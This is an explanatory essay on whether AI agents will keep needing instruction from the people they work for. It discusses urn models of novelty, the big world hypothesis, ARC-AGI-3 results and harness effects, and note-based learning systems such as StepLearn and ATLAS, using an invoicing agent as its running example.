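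They imagine an urn of balls in different colours. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with r more of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, the person also adds n + 1 balls in new colours. The extra balls of the drawn colour represent habit, and the new colours represent possibilities that a novelty opens up, as when a listener discovers a singer and looks for similar ones.

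How fast novelty grows depends on n and r. When n is smaller than r, the number of colours drawn grows in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power n/r. With n = 5 and r = 8, the power is 0.625, so ten times as many draws produce about 4.2 times as many colours. When n is larger than r, growth is linear; with n = 10 and r = 8, about 18 per cent of draws produce a new colour however long the drawing continues. When n equals r, the number of colours grows in proportion to the number of draws divided by its logarithm.

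Liang's constant ν therefore describes tasks in which every answer raises many new questions. Some tasks may well be like that. If the owner decides to let customers pay in instalments, the agent next needs to know about interest, missed instalments and how to word a reminder for half a debt. Latent preferences could have the same effect, since each draft the owner sees may bring out new wishes. Other decisions raise no further questions. Once the owner has chosen a number format for credit notes, for example, the agent can apply it a thousand times.

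If novelties never trigger others, growth is slower still. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) discusses an earlier urn, which the mathematician Fred Hoppe devised to model the evolution of genes. A new colour appears only when one special ball is drawn. If that ball has weight w and every draw adds one ordinary ball, then after t draws the chance that the next one brings a new colour is w/(w + t), so the number of colours grows logarithmically. With w = 100, this chance follows the slow-start curve, except that it begins at 1 instead of 0.3. Liang's logarithmic case would thus suit a task whose open questions are independent of each other.

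The order of the work may matter too. In a second version of their urn, Tria and colleagues gave more weight to colours related to the last one drawn. With n = 10, r = 8 and a weight of 0.3 for unrelated colours, the power fell to 0.375, from 1 (linear growth) in the basic urn with the same n and r. They built this version because related novelties cluster in real data. In the Wikipedia and Last.fm records, related events came closer together than in the same records after random shuffling, and individual users showed the same pattern. By analogy, an agent that finishes all the work on reminders before starting on discounts might meet fewer new questions than one that switches between them. This is only a guess about delegated work, because the urn doesn't model an owner or an agent.

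The data have a similar weakness as evidence about ν, because Heaps' law counts first appearances rather than decisions that need the person. A customer's name can be new to the agent without raising a question, and a customer of thirty years can raise one by disputing a bill for the first time. The measured values of β show that new things can become rarer at a rate between Liang's two extremes, but not which rate applies to an agent.

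### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give another reason to doubt that an agent can ever finish learning. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it, and has to keep updating its approximations. Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, summarises this idea, which they call the big world hypothesis. Sutton even objects to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual.

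Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Earlier work had assumed limits on the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as a small program that runs inside a larger computation, its environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could in principle run an agent. The rest of the grid would be the agent's world, which is larger than the patch whatever the patch's size.

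The agent also needs a goal. Lewandowski and colleagues propose "interactivity", which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the behaviour. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and argue that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, they measured interactivity by how much continued learning reduced prediction error, compared with an agent that had stopped learning. Standard deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained it better and improved as they grew larger.

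The result depends on the agent's goal. An agent that seeks out new things to predict will never run out of them, because it changes its behaviour to find more. An invoicing agent has a narrower job, and a small firm has a limited number of policies for it to learn. The hypothesis is also mainly about the environment. New tax rules, software updates and customers would require the agent to keep learning, but it could look up much of this itself. A big world is therefore a stronger reason to expect that agents will always have something to learn than that their owners will always have to teach them.

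The hypothesis does affect the owner when the agent's capacity is limited. An agent that can't store everything might discard the owner's reasons to make room for details of the database, and the owner would then have to repeat those reasons.

### When a project enters a new phase

The curves so far fall smoothly, but projects often move on to a different kind of work partway through, and ν(t) can jump back up each time they do. The agent may spend its first weeks importing old records, then design the invoices, then write the rules for late payers. What it learned about the owner's wishes for old records may not help much with the tone of a payment reminder.

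Suppose the 1,000 decisions fall into ten phases of 100, and nothing the agent learns in one phase carries over to the next. With α = 0.5, novelty falls from 0.3 to 0.03 within each phase, then returns to 0.3. Each phase needs about 5.6 answers, so the whole job needs 56, compared with 19 if novelty declined without interruption. A job of a hundred such phases needs 558, compared with 60. The number of answers again grows linearly with the length of the job, even though the agent learns quickly within each phase. The owner still gives less than a fifth of the answers that a constant ν of 0.3 would require.

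Such interruptions increase the number of answers needed more when an agent learns slowly. On the slow-start curve, novelty has only just halved by the end of a 100-decision phase. Ten phases would take about 207 answers, nearly three times the 72 needed for the uninterrupted job.

In practice, some experience usually carries over from one phase to the next. In the study of aircraft production, some but not all of a firm's experience transferred from one generation of an aircraft to the next. If every phase after the first began at half the original novelty, the job of ten phases with α = 0.5 would need about 31 answers. Each extra phase would still add the same number of answers, so the total would grow linearly. To slow growth further, each phase would have to begin with less novelty than the one before. The agent would need to learn things about the owner that hold across phases, such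 as a general willingness to lose a little money rather than offend a regular customer.

### Where a task begins and ends

The instruction needed for the same work can grow linearly with the number of decisions or more slowly, depending on what counts as one task. A new bookkeeper might handle 250 jobs in a year, each with 40 decisions. Suppose the share of decisions that need the manager is constant within a job but falls from one job to the next, and is 0.3 × j^(−0.5) in job number j. The bookkeeper would ask 12 questions in the first job, fewer than one on average in the last, and about 362 over the year.

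Liang's law holds if each job counts as a task but fails if the whole year does, even though the bookkeeper learns the same things either way. At any point in the year, a job twice as long would need twice as many questions. But a second year of the same work would double the number of decisions from 10,000 to 20,000 and add only about 157 questions.

Liang describes ν as a decreasing function of all the interaction so far between agents and people. Liang says this decline changes which decisions are routine but doesn't change the law for any given task. But the condition that would falsify the framework applies only within a single task, and the paper gives no rule for where a task ends.

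The distinction matters in practice when the agent has no earlier jobs to learn from. The owner who commissions one project of 10,000 decisions can't first give the agent 250 smaller projects. The bookkeeper's progress is reassuring here only if the agent can use what it learns in early parts of the project in later parts, as the bookkeeper used what it learned on one job in the next.

Researchers could avoid defining a task by counting every decision an agent makes for the same person and recording which ones needed that person's input. The record would show how the need for input declines within each job, whether it jumps when a new job starts, and how often the agent asks again about things it once knew. It would have to cover many agents and owners, because each owner answers few questions. On the curve for α = 0.5, an owner answers only about six questions in the first hundred decisions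 and thirteen in the next nine hundred, which is too few to tell a steady decline from one that has already stopped.

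## Whether current models generalise worse than people

The more widely the agent can apply each answer, the fewer answers the owner has to give. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). A model generalises when it performs well on cases that differ from those it learned from. An agent that generalised badly might learn how to treat one late payer and still have to ask about the next.

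Sutskever wanted to explain why models did well on difficult tests but had less effect on the economy than their scores suggested. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix an error in a program, and the model introduces a second error. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first one, and the two can go on alternating. He suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or that developers may take their ideas for training exercises from the benchmarks they want to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, training based on benchmarks would make them better at tests than at work.

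Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

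His other example was a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. Sutskever thinks people can do this because they have a robust value function, an internal sense of how well things are going, so the teenager notices at once when a turn goes badly. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. Patel gave an example closer to the invoicing job. Junior researchers pick up a mentor's way of thinking from conversations and from seeing the mentor's code, and nobody has to design a graded curriculum.

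Sutskever has seen a great deal of model training, so his opinion is some evidence, but the interview contains no measurements. The two students are hypothetical, though he remembered a real one like the second, and he didn't say how often the bug returns. He declined to describe the learning principle that he thinks models lack. He also has a commercial interest, since his company is pursuing a different approach from its larger rivals.

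His claim combines several claims that researchers can test separately. Compared with people, models may need more data in training, take longer to learn an unfamiliar environment once in use, transfer less of what they learn from narrow practice to related tasks, or fail more often after small changes to a task.

### How much data training takes

Language models train on far more words than children hear. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text modelled on what children hear. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. A child hears a few million words a year, so the larger limit is roughly what a child hears over a whole childhood. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is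 over 100,000 times the larger BabyLM limit.

The model ends up knowing far more law, chemistry and Portuguese than any twelve-year-old, so this ratio doesn't mean that children learn 100,000 times as efficiently. Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply. A fair comparison would fix a level of skill and compare how much experience each learner needed to reach it. BabyLM comes closer to this, since it limits how much text a model trains on and then tests grammar and language understanding. But children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so one BabyLM track limits only the amount of text and allows other kinds of data.

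People might also need less data because evolution prepared them for some tasks. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision, hearing and movement. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home. He rejects the explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn even these quickly, he argues, they must have a better method of learning than current models.

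The argument is weaker than it looks, because a new skill can depend on old abilities. Programming draws on language, planning and keeping track of objects. The student who practises for 100 hours has also been awake for about 100,000 hours by the age of eighteen, and spent some of that time on arithmetic, reading and following instructions. Sutskever's comparison leaves out this earlier learning, which is as misleading as comparing two models without counting their earlier training. Still, whatever the source of a new bookkeeper's head start, it leaves the employer with less to explain.

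Inefficient training may not matter much if many people share the cost. A $1 billion training run would cost $10 per user if 100 million people used the model. This works for knowledge that many users need, such as how companies usually handle sales tax, but no other firm will pay to teach a model the owner's policy on customers of thirty years. Patel points out that copies of a model could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they learn, which people can't do. An agent might learn from this pooled experience how most small firms treat late payers, but the owner would still have to say whether this firm does the same.

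### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives people and models the same unfamiliar environments and counts how many actions each needs. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so the player needs only basic notions, such as that objects persist, that they fall and that some of them pursue goals.

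Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, while later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. A player who learned nothing from the early levels would struggle with the late ones, so the games test learning during the task.

The score for a level depends on a, the number of actions the agent took, and h, the number that a typical successful person took:

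S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes between them. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 three times as much. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29 per cent. An agent that finishes the game but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent.

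A middling score can therefore come from getting stuck or from playing slowly. Very low scores are easier to interpret, because the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level, so any level it completes earns about 4 per cent or more. A model that scores 0.5 per cent overall must have completed very few levels. Finishing only the first level in one game out of ten, at human speed, would earn about that much.

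### The scores in 2026

Models went from almost complete failure to human level in about six months. All the scores in the table below come from 55 games that the foundation keeps from the public. The March score is from the foundation's paper, the May score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

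| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure reflects a later change to the scoring. At launch, The Decoder reported 0.25 per cent for Opus 4.6 and a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation then based h on the median successful player instead of the second-best, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent. ARC Prize has since listed 96.37 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 72.44 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The GPT-6.1 Sol result probably used OpenAI's context management, because the same list shows 99.95 per cent for GPT-6.

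With that context management, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people.

Astra's weights stayed fixed during play, so whatever it learned about a game had to be in its context. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the next moves in order. In one game it was still keeping such notes after 700 frames.

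The learning required few moves but a lot of computing. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the harness contributes

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games in different harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

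In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

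Preserved reasoning doesn't fully explain the adapter's advantage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than its best score in the standard harness. At that setting there was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so the advantage presumably came from how the adapter handles the game's history.

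If so much depends on the harness, one could object that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure the model at all. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer, provided that the tester reports them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes results both with such settings and with the standard harness, though it still thinks that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard one.

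Testing with the adapter seems more relevant to how much instruction an agent needs, because people use agents in similar software. It is also closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

Good evidence supports Chollet's objection to custom harnesses. A team at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, TR87, but the score stayed at 0 on the game BP35. Some of the intelligence behind the TR87 result evidently came from the harness's designers, and it didn't carry over to BP35.

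Harnesses also determine how a model sees the game. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that perception limits scores on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the first level of a maze game as 4,096 numbers and failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture of the same level, it completed the level in 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a description of the layout and could write code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. People would presumably also struggle if they received the level as 4,096 numbers.

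But this was a single trial of each format on one level. Banwait's own agent provides weaker support. Without the written description of the layout, it still solved 143 of the 183 public levels, and adding the description raised its efficiency score only from 59.4 to 63.5 per cent. The foundation concludes the opposite from the Duke result, that perception is not what holds models back, but one success on a TR87 variant can't establish that for the other games either. Still, both findings suggest that some of the early failures reflected how the model received the game, and not only its ability to learn.

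### Which people set the baseline

The foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten testers who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In one game all ten testers finished, but in BP35 only two of fourteen did. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

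Two kinds of selection make people look better at the games than they are. The designers revised or dropped games that too few testers could finish, and the baseline for each level includes only the people who completed it. When models scored below 1 per cent, the fair comparison was with a human score of about 48 per cent rather than 100. That gap is still too large for selection to explain. The selection also makes Astra's result more impressive, because on most levels Astra beat the median of the people who succeeded.

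Some people who failed might have succeeded with more patience. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, although testers could play for up to 30. Those who gave up within 20 minutes had typically played for less than five. Testers received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 and only $5 extra for each game they finished, so moving on to an easier game could make sense. People with a stronger incentive would probably have finished more games, though not necessarily in fewer moves.

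### Transfer and small changes

A model might learn an unfamiliar game quickly because it has practised on thousands of similar ones. The foundation believes that this happened with the previous two versions of its benchmark, whether by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for example, had apparently seen a lot of ARC data in training. It correctly referred to the number 3 as green in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or explain its colour code.

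For the third version, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. It also checked whether games were too alike by testing whether one program could solve two of them and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. These precautions make memorised solutions unlikely, but they can't stop a developer from generating similar games and training on them.

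The Decoder reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, although the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

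Opus 5 looks a little like the student with 10,000 hours of practice here. But the reported comparison is between models, so it can't show that people would have transferred their skills better. To test Sutskever's claim, researchers would have to let people and models practise on the same narrow set of puzzles until they reached the same level, then give both a related set. His examples don't test it either, because nobody measured what either student could do before practising.

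There is even less evidence about small changes. The recurring bug suggests that models can lose track of a simple constraint when a request changes slightly, but Sutskever gave no figures, and the models he described are now a year old. Banwait's trial shows that a change of format can make an easy level impossible, though turning a picture into numbers is a large change for a person. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning set to "none", 17.5 per cent with "low" and 62.7 per cent with "max". A person who thought a little before each move would probably not do worse than one who didn't think at all, but no human tester faced an equivalent choice.

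A better test would be to mirror the board or swap the colours in a game that both people and a model had finished, then count how many extra moves each needed. ARC Prize has published step-by-step records of all 342 human attempts on the public games, which could provide the human move counts for the unaltered versions.

### From slow training to learning on the job

Even if models generalise worse than people, they may not learn slowly during a task. Training and in-context learning are different processes, and an inefficient training process can produce an efficient learner. Evolution, for example, took hundreds of millions of years to produce humans, who can learn to drive in ten hours. If models did learn slowly during a task, that would support Liang's assumption that novelty stays constant while the agent works.

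Astra's results are evidence that this can happen. However much training Astra needed, it then mastered most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median successful person. Sutskever's claim may be right about training and still be of little use for predicting how many questions an agent will ask in its second week.

Part of this efficiency may come from prior knowledge rather than learning during the task. When Opus 5 stated the rules of a puzzle before its first move, it was relying on what it already knew. In Liang's terms, such a model starts with a lower ν, whereas a model that learns lowers its ν during the task. A count of total actions combines the two effects. Researchers could separate them by starting some agents directly on level 5 and comparing them with agents that had played levels 1 to 4.

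OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to such a comparison. It used the same model and the same games, but varied how much the harness preserved of what had happened earlier. The score almost tripled when the harness preserved more. Prior knowledge can't explain that difference, since both versions had the same weights. Some of the gain may have come from a less crowded context, which Bigio and Sanders say can slightly improve performance, but much of it probably came from the model using its earlier experience in the same game.

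In these games, the model learned how an environment works. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A player can find out what a key does by pressing it, just as the invoicing agent can find out how the database stores tax by running a query. The player also has to work out an unstated goal, which seems closer to learning what the owner wants, except that the goal is the same for every player and the game moves on to the next level when the player reaches it. An invoicing system gives no such signal when the agent treats a customer of thirty years the right way. The agent could send the reminder, see no error message, and learn only weeks later, if at all, that the owner would have preferred a phone call.

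## Learning by keeping experience in the context or in notes

An agent with fixed weights can improve only if the text in its context improves. Methods for improving that text differ in what they keep, when they write it down and how they choose what to bring back into the context.

### Records, reflections and procedures

The harness can record what the agent saw, what it did and what happened in each attempt. When a similar task comes up, the harness searches the records, for instance by comparing their wording with the new request, and copies one or two successful ones into the context for the model to imitate. But the record of a whole import may run to thousands of words, most of which won't matter next time.

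A written reflection is shorter than the full record of an attempt. After an attempt, the model rereads the record and writes down what went wrong and what to try instead, and the harness includes this note in the next attempt. Reflexion (2023) was an early system of this kind. The agent can also turn what worked into a procedure, such as "fill in the tax field, import ten invoices, compare the totals", and save it as text or a program. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built a library of such programs and reused them in later tasks.

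Zhao, Li and colleagues point out in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) that in most such systems, the agent may consult its notes before every step but adds to them only when an attempt is over. That suits an agent with many short tasks, but an agent with a single job of 1,000 decisions would finish it before recording any lessons.

### How StepLearn tests a rule before trusting it

Their own system, StepLearn, can write a lesson after any step. After each action, a simple program compares what the agent saw before and after. If the page has changed, an error has appeared, a score has arrived or two steps have brought no progress, the program calls a second, smaller model, the learner. The learner proposes at most one rule, which consists of a condition, a policy and an effect that anyone following the policy should see. In the invoicing job, the rule might be that when importing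 from the old database, the agent should fill in the tax field first, and no error should then appear.

The harness then makes two copies of the rule. The agent can use the first copy from the next step until the end of the episode (one attempt at one task). The second copy is a candidate for permanent use and stays hidden from the agent until it has passed a test in later episodes.

For the test, the harness waits until the agent chooses the type of action that the rule concerns, in a matching setting. It fixes the rule's prediction before the action runs, then compares the prediction with the result. Each episode can contribute only one verdict on a rule, and episodes that helped to create the rule don't count. If n episodes have given a verdict and n⁺ of them supported the rule, the harness promotes it when

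n⁺ ≥ 2 and n⁺/n ≥ 0.67

Two confirmations are enough to promote a rule if nothing contradicts it. After one contradiction, the rule needs three confirmations, because two out of three falls just short of the required 0.67. A promoted rule can guide the agent in later episodes, but the harness keeps monitoring it and can withdraw it if it seems unhelpful.

This procedure tests whether a rule predicts correctly, which is easier than testing whether it helps. In one recorded example from a shopping site, the rule was to click the "My Account" link to reach the account page. The expected effects were a changed web address and progress towards the agent's goal. Clicking a link nearly always changes the address, so half of that prediction was almost certain to come true. The procedure also treats success and failure unequally, since success at the end of an episode can count in favour of a rule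 that is still undecided, but failure counts against it only if the agent was stuck in a loop. Zhao and colleagues call their thresholds heuristic and leave the question of whether the rules cause better results to future work.

The test also depends on effects that a program can detect, such as an error message or a new page. An instruction to phone anyone who has been a customer for thirty years could guide the agent for the rest of the episode, but the harness could not test it because there would be no such effect to detect.

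### How much StepLearn improved results

Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 browser tasks across five websites, from a benchmark called WebArena-Lite, and on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which the agent might have to clean or heat an object. The agent went through each set five times and could take at most 25 actions per website task and 50 per household task. One version of the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the other Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model the researchers ran themselves. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts over all five rounds:

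| Method | What it keeps | Websites, GPT-5-mini | Household, GPT-5-mini | Websites, Qwen | Household, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing between attempts | 46.5 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| Memory | The history itself | 45.8 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 76.4 |
| Reflexion | Written reflections | 47.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 68.4 |
| JitRL | Experience that shifts the odds of each action | 43.9 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 72.8 |
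| AWM | Routines taken from past work | 49.6 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 80.8 |
| EvoTest | A revised set-up of the agent | 55.6 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 83.9 |
| StepLearn | Rules from single steps | 59.9 | 84.0 | 57.8 | 88.1 |

StepLearn came first in all four comparisons and beat two methods that retrained the Qwen model. It led EvoTest by 2.2 to 12.7 points, and the smallest lead amounts to 17 more successes in 775 attempts. On the websites, replacing the small learner with GPT-5-mini itself lowered StepLearn's score by 4.0 points, nearly as much as its 4.3-point lead over EvoTest with the same agent. However, some of the larger learner's calls had timed out.

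The most useful comparison for learning during a task is a version of StepLearn that still wrote and tested rules but withheld each new rule for the rest of the episode. Success on the websites fell by 3.1 points with GPT-5-mini and 6.6 with Qwen. In the household tasks, it fell by 2.2 and 0.9 points respectively. Lessons from early steps therefore seemed to help modestly with later steps of the same task. Nobody knows whether the benefit would be larger over 1,000 decisions, where a lesson has more chances to be useful but is also more likely to become irrelevant.

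The large improvement on household tasks with GPT-5-mini is harder to attribute to learning. In its first round, StepLearn completed 85.1 per cent of the tasks and failed 20, or about three for each of the six task types. Each type had its own memory, which started empty. For learning to explain the improvement, an agent that normally fails four times in five would have had to become reliable after about three failures on each type. StepLearn's prompt also contains general advice on finding and placing objects, which could explain much of the difference if the static agent didn't have it.

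### ATLAS and lessons from a stronger model

ATLAS, the system in *Continual Learning, Not Training* (Jaglan and Barnes, 2025), takes lessons from a teacher instead of from the agent's own steps. A student model attempts a task while a stronger teacher model watches and gives general principles as advice. Other models score both the student's work and the advice. The harness then distils what happened into two "pamphlets", one with principles and typical mistakes for the teacher, the other with concrete steps and checks for the student. When a similar task comes up, the harness adds the relevant pamphlets to the context. ATLAS has no equivalent of StepLearn's trial period, so a lesson's quality depends on the teacher and the scoring models.

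Jaglan and Barnes used GPT-5 as the teacher and GPT-5-mini as the student on 98 questions about a simulated cyberattack. For one question, the student had to find the identifier of an account involved in suspicious activity on a computer. It first gave an unverified answer without searching the security logs systematically. The teacher advised it to list the relevant sources before naming anyone, and the student found the right account on the next attempt.

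With this help, the student answered 54.1 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 40.4 per cent without it (on 47 of the questions) and 48.0 per cent for GPT-5 working alone. Its success rate did not rise as pamphlets accumulated, and was 52.0 per cent on the first 25 questions and 52.6 per cent on the last 38. Over the same stretch, its token use fell from about 101,000 to 67,000 per question. The student apparently learned to reach its answers with less searching, but not to answer more questions correctly. Whether it used fewer tokens than the unaided student depends on the comparison, because the unaided student used about 142,000 in Jaglan and Barnes's own run but only 61,562 in the benchmark's official results.

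These scores include help from a stronger model during the work. To test the student without this help, Jaglan and Barnes removed the teacher, stopped adding to the pamphlets and gave the student questions about a different attack. It scored 41 out of 100, compared with 28 in the official results. Some of this gain may again come from differences in set-up, since their unaided student had also beaten the official score on the first attack. But the result suggests that written advice can help a model with cases the advice did not cover.

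The teacher in ATLAS, like the firm's owner, watches the work and explains how to do it better, so counting how often the teacher had to step in would have come close to measuring ν. Jaglan and Barnes report tokens and success rates instead.

### What limits an agent that works from notes

An agent has limited room for stored experience. StepLearn retrieves at most six rules at a time, and on the websites it shortens each earlier observation to about 1,800 characters. The owner's answers take up little space, however. If each of the 300 answers is 50 words long, they total about 20,000 tokens, or 2 per cent of a context window of one million. The 25 kilobytes of notes that Claude Code loads at the start of a session would hold only about 80 such answers, so the agent would have to look up the rest.

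An agent searching its notes may miss one that would help. For example, when a customer disputes a bill, the relevant advice may be in a note about late payment that shares few words with the complaint. The agent may also use a note that is irrelevant to the task. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on learning through notes and long contexts, reports that Kimi K2.5 always found a way to bring up a stored note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The essay argues that newer models use their notes better, and predicts that this kind of learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

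Notes can also be wrong or go out of date. If the owner shortens the wait before a reminder from 21 days to 14, the agent may later retrieve both figures. In the household tasks, StepLearn's results with GPT-5-mini dropped from 81.3 per cent in the fourth round to 67.9 per cent in the fifth when the harness no longer withdrew or downgraded unhelpful rules. AWM's success rate with the same model fell from 62.7 to 53.7 per cent over the five rounds. More experience does not always make an agent better, and ν could rise during a task if bad lessons pile up.

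Keeping the whole interaction history in the context is expensive. In the household tasks, this method cost $188.80, compared with $43.60 for the static agent and $48.60 for StepLearn, and it succeeded less than half as often as StepLearn.

Much of the memory that a long context needs goes to the key-value cache, the numbers that the model computes for each token and stores for reuse. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to shrink this cache. The model writes and answers questions about a long document, and training on the results produces a much smaller cache without changing the model's weights. Hazy Research reports answers of the same quality with 38.6 times less memory. Because each document needs its own training run, the method is better suited to a manual that many people consult than to an instruction the owner gave a minute ago.

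### Whether months of work could fit into the context

People often say that a new employee becomes productive only after six months. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, June 2026) describes the view that a model could hold all six months of experience in its context. Models already learn quickly within a session, and they can do so over increasingly long stretches of work. On this view, if context windows keep growing, nobody will need to change a model's weights to teach it a job.

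The number of tokens needed to hold six months of work depends on what the agent stores. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that one million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and ten million cover about six hours. At that rate, six months of office work, or roughly 1,000 hours, would take 1.7 billion tokens. Epoch AI also estimates, more optimistically, that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience if text and sound are enough. According to Transformer, several companies now offer context windows of one to two million tokens.

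Patel illustrates the memory problem with Llama 3 70B, whose cache grows by 320 kilobytes with every token. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights, and forty million would take nearly 13 terabytes. But Patel says engineers have many working ideas for smaller caches, so he doesn't think memory is the fundamental obstacle.

Patel's deeper objection is that learning means compressing experience. People get better at a job by extracting a few insights from it, not by remembering every day word for word, and he thinks this compression lets them handle new cases. He also doubts that training on short tasks prepares a model to work well over very long stretches. Whatever a model learns in its context doesn't reach other users unless developers put it into the weights.

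That last point matters more to an AI company than to the owner of one firm, who needs the agent to remember an answer until the invoicing system is finished. Experience can also be compressed without changing the model's weights, as in StepLearn's rules and the ATLAS pamphlets. It remains uncertain whether text can hold everything worth keeping.

In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compared agents that leave each other notes to a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student tries it once and writes advice for the next. Patel argues that no matter how many students take a turn, nothing they could write would enable the next one to play well at the first attempt.

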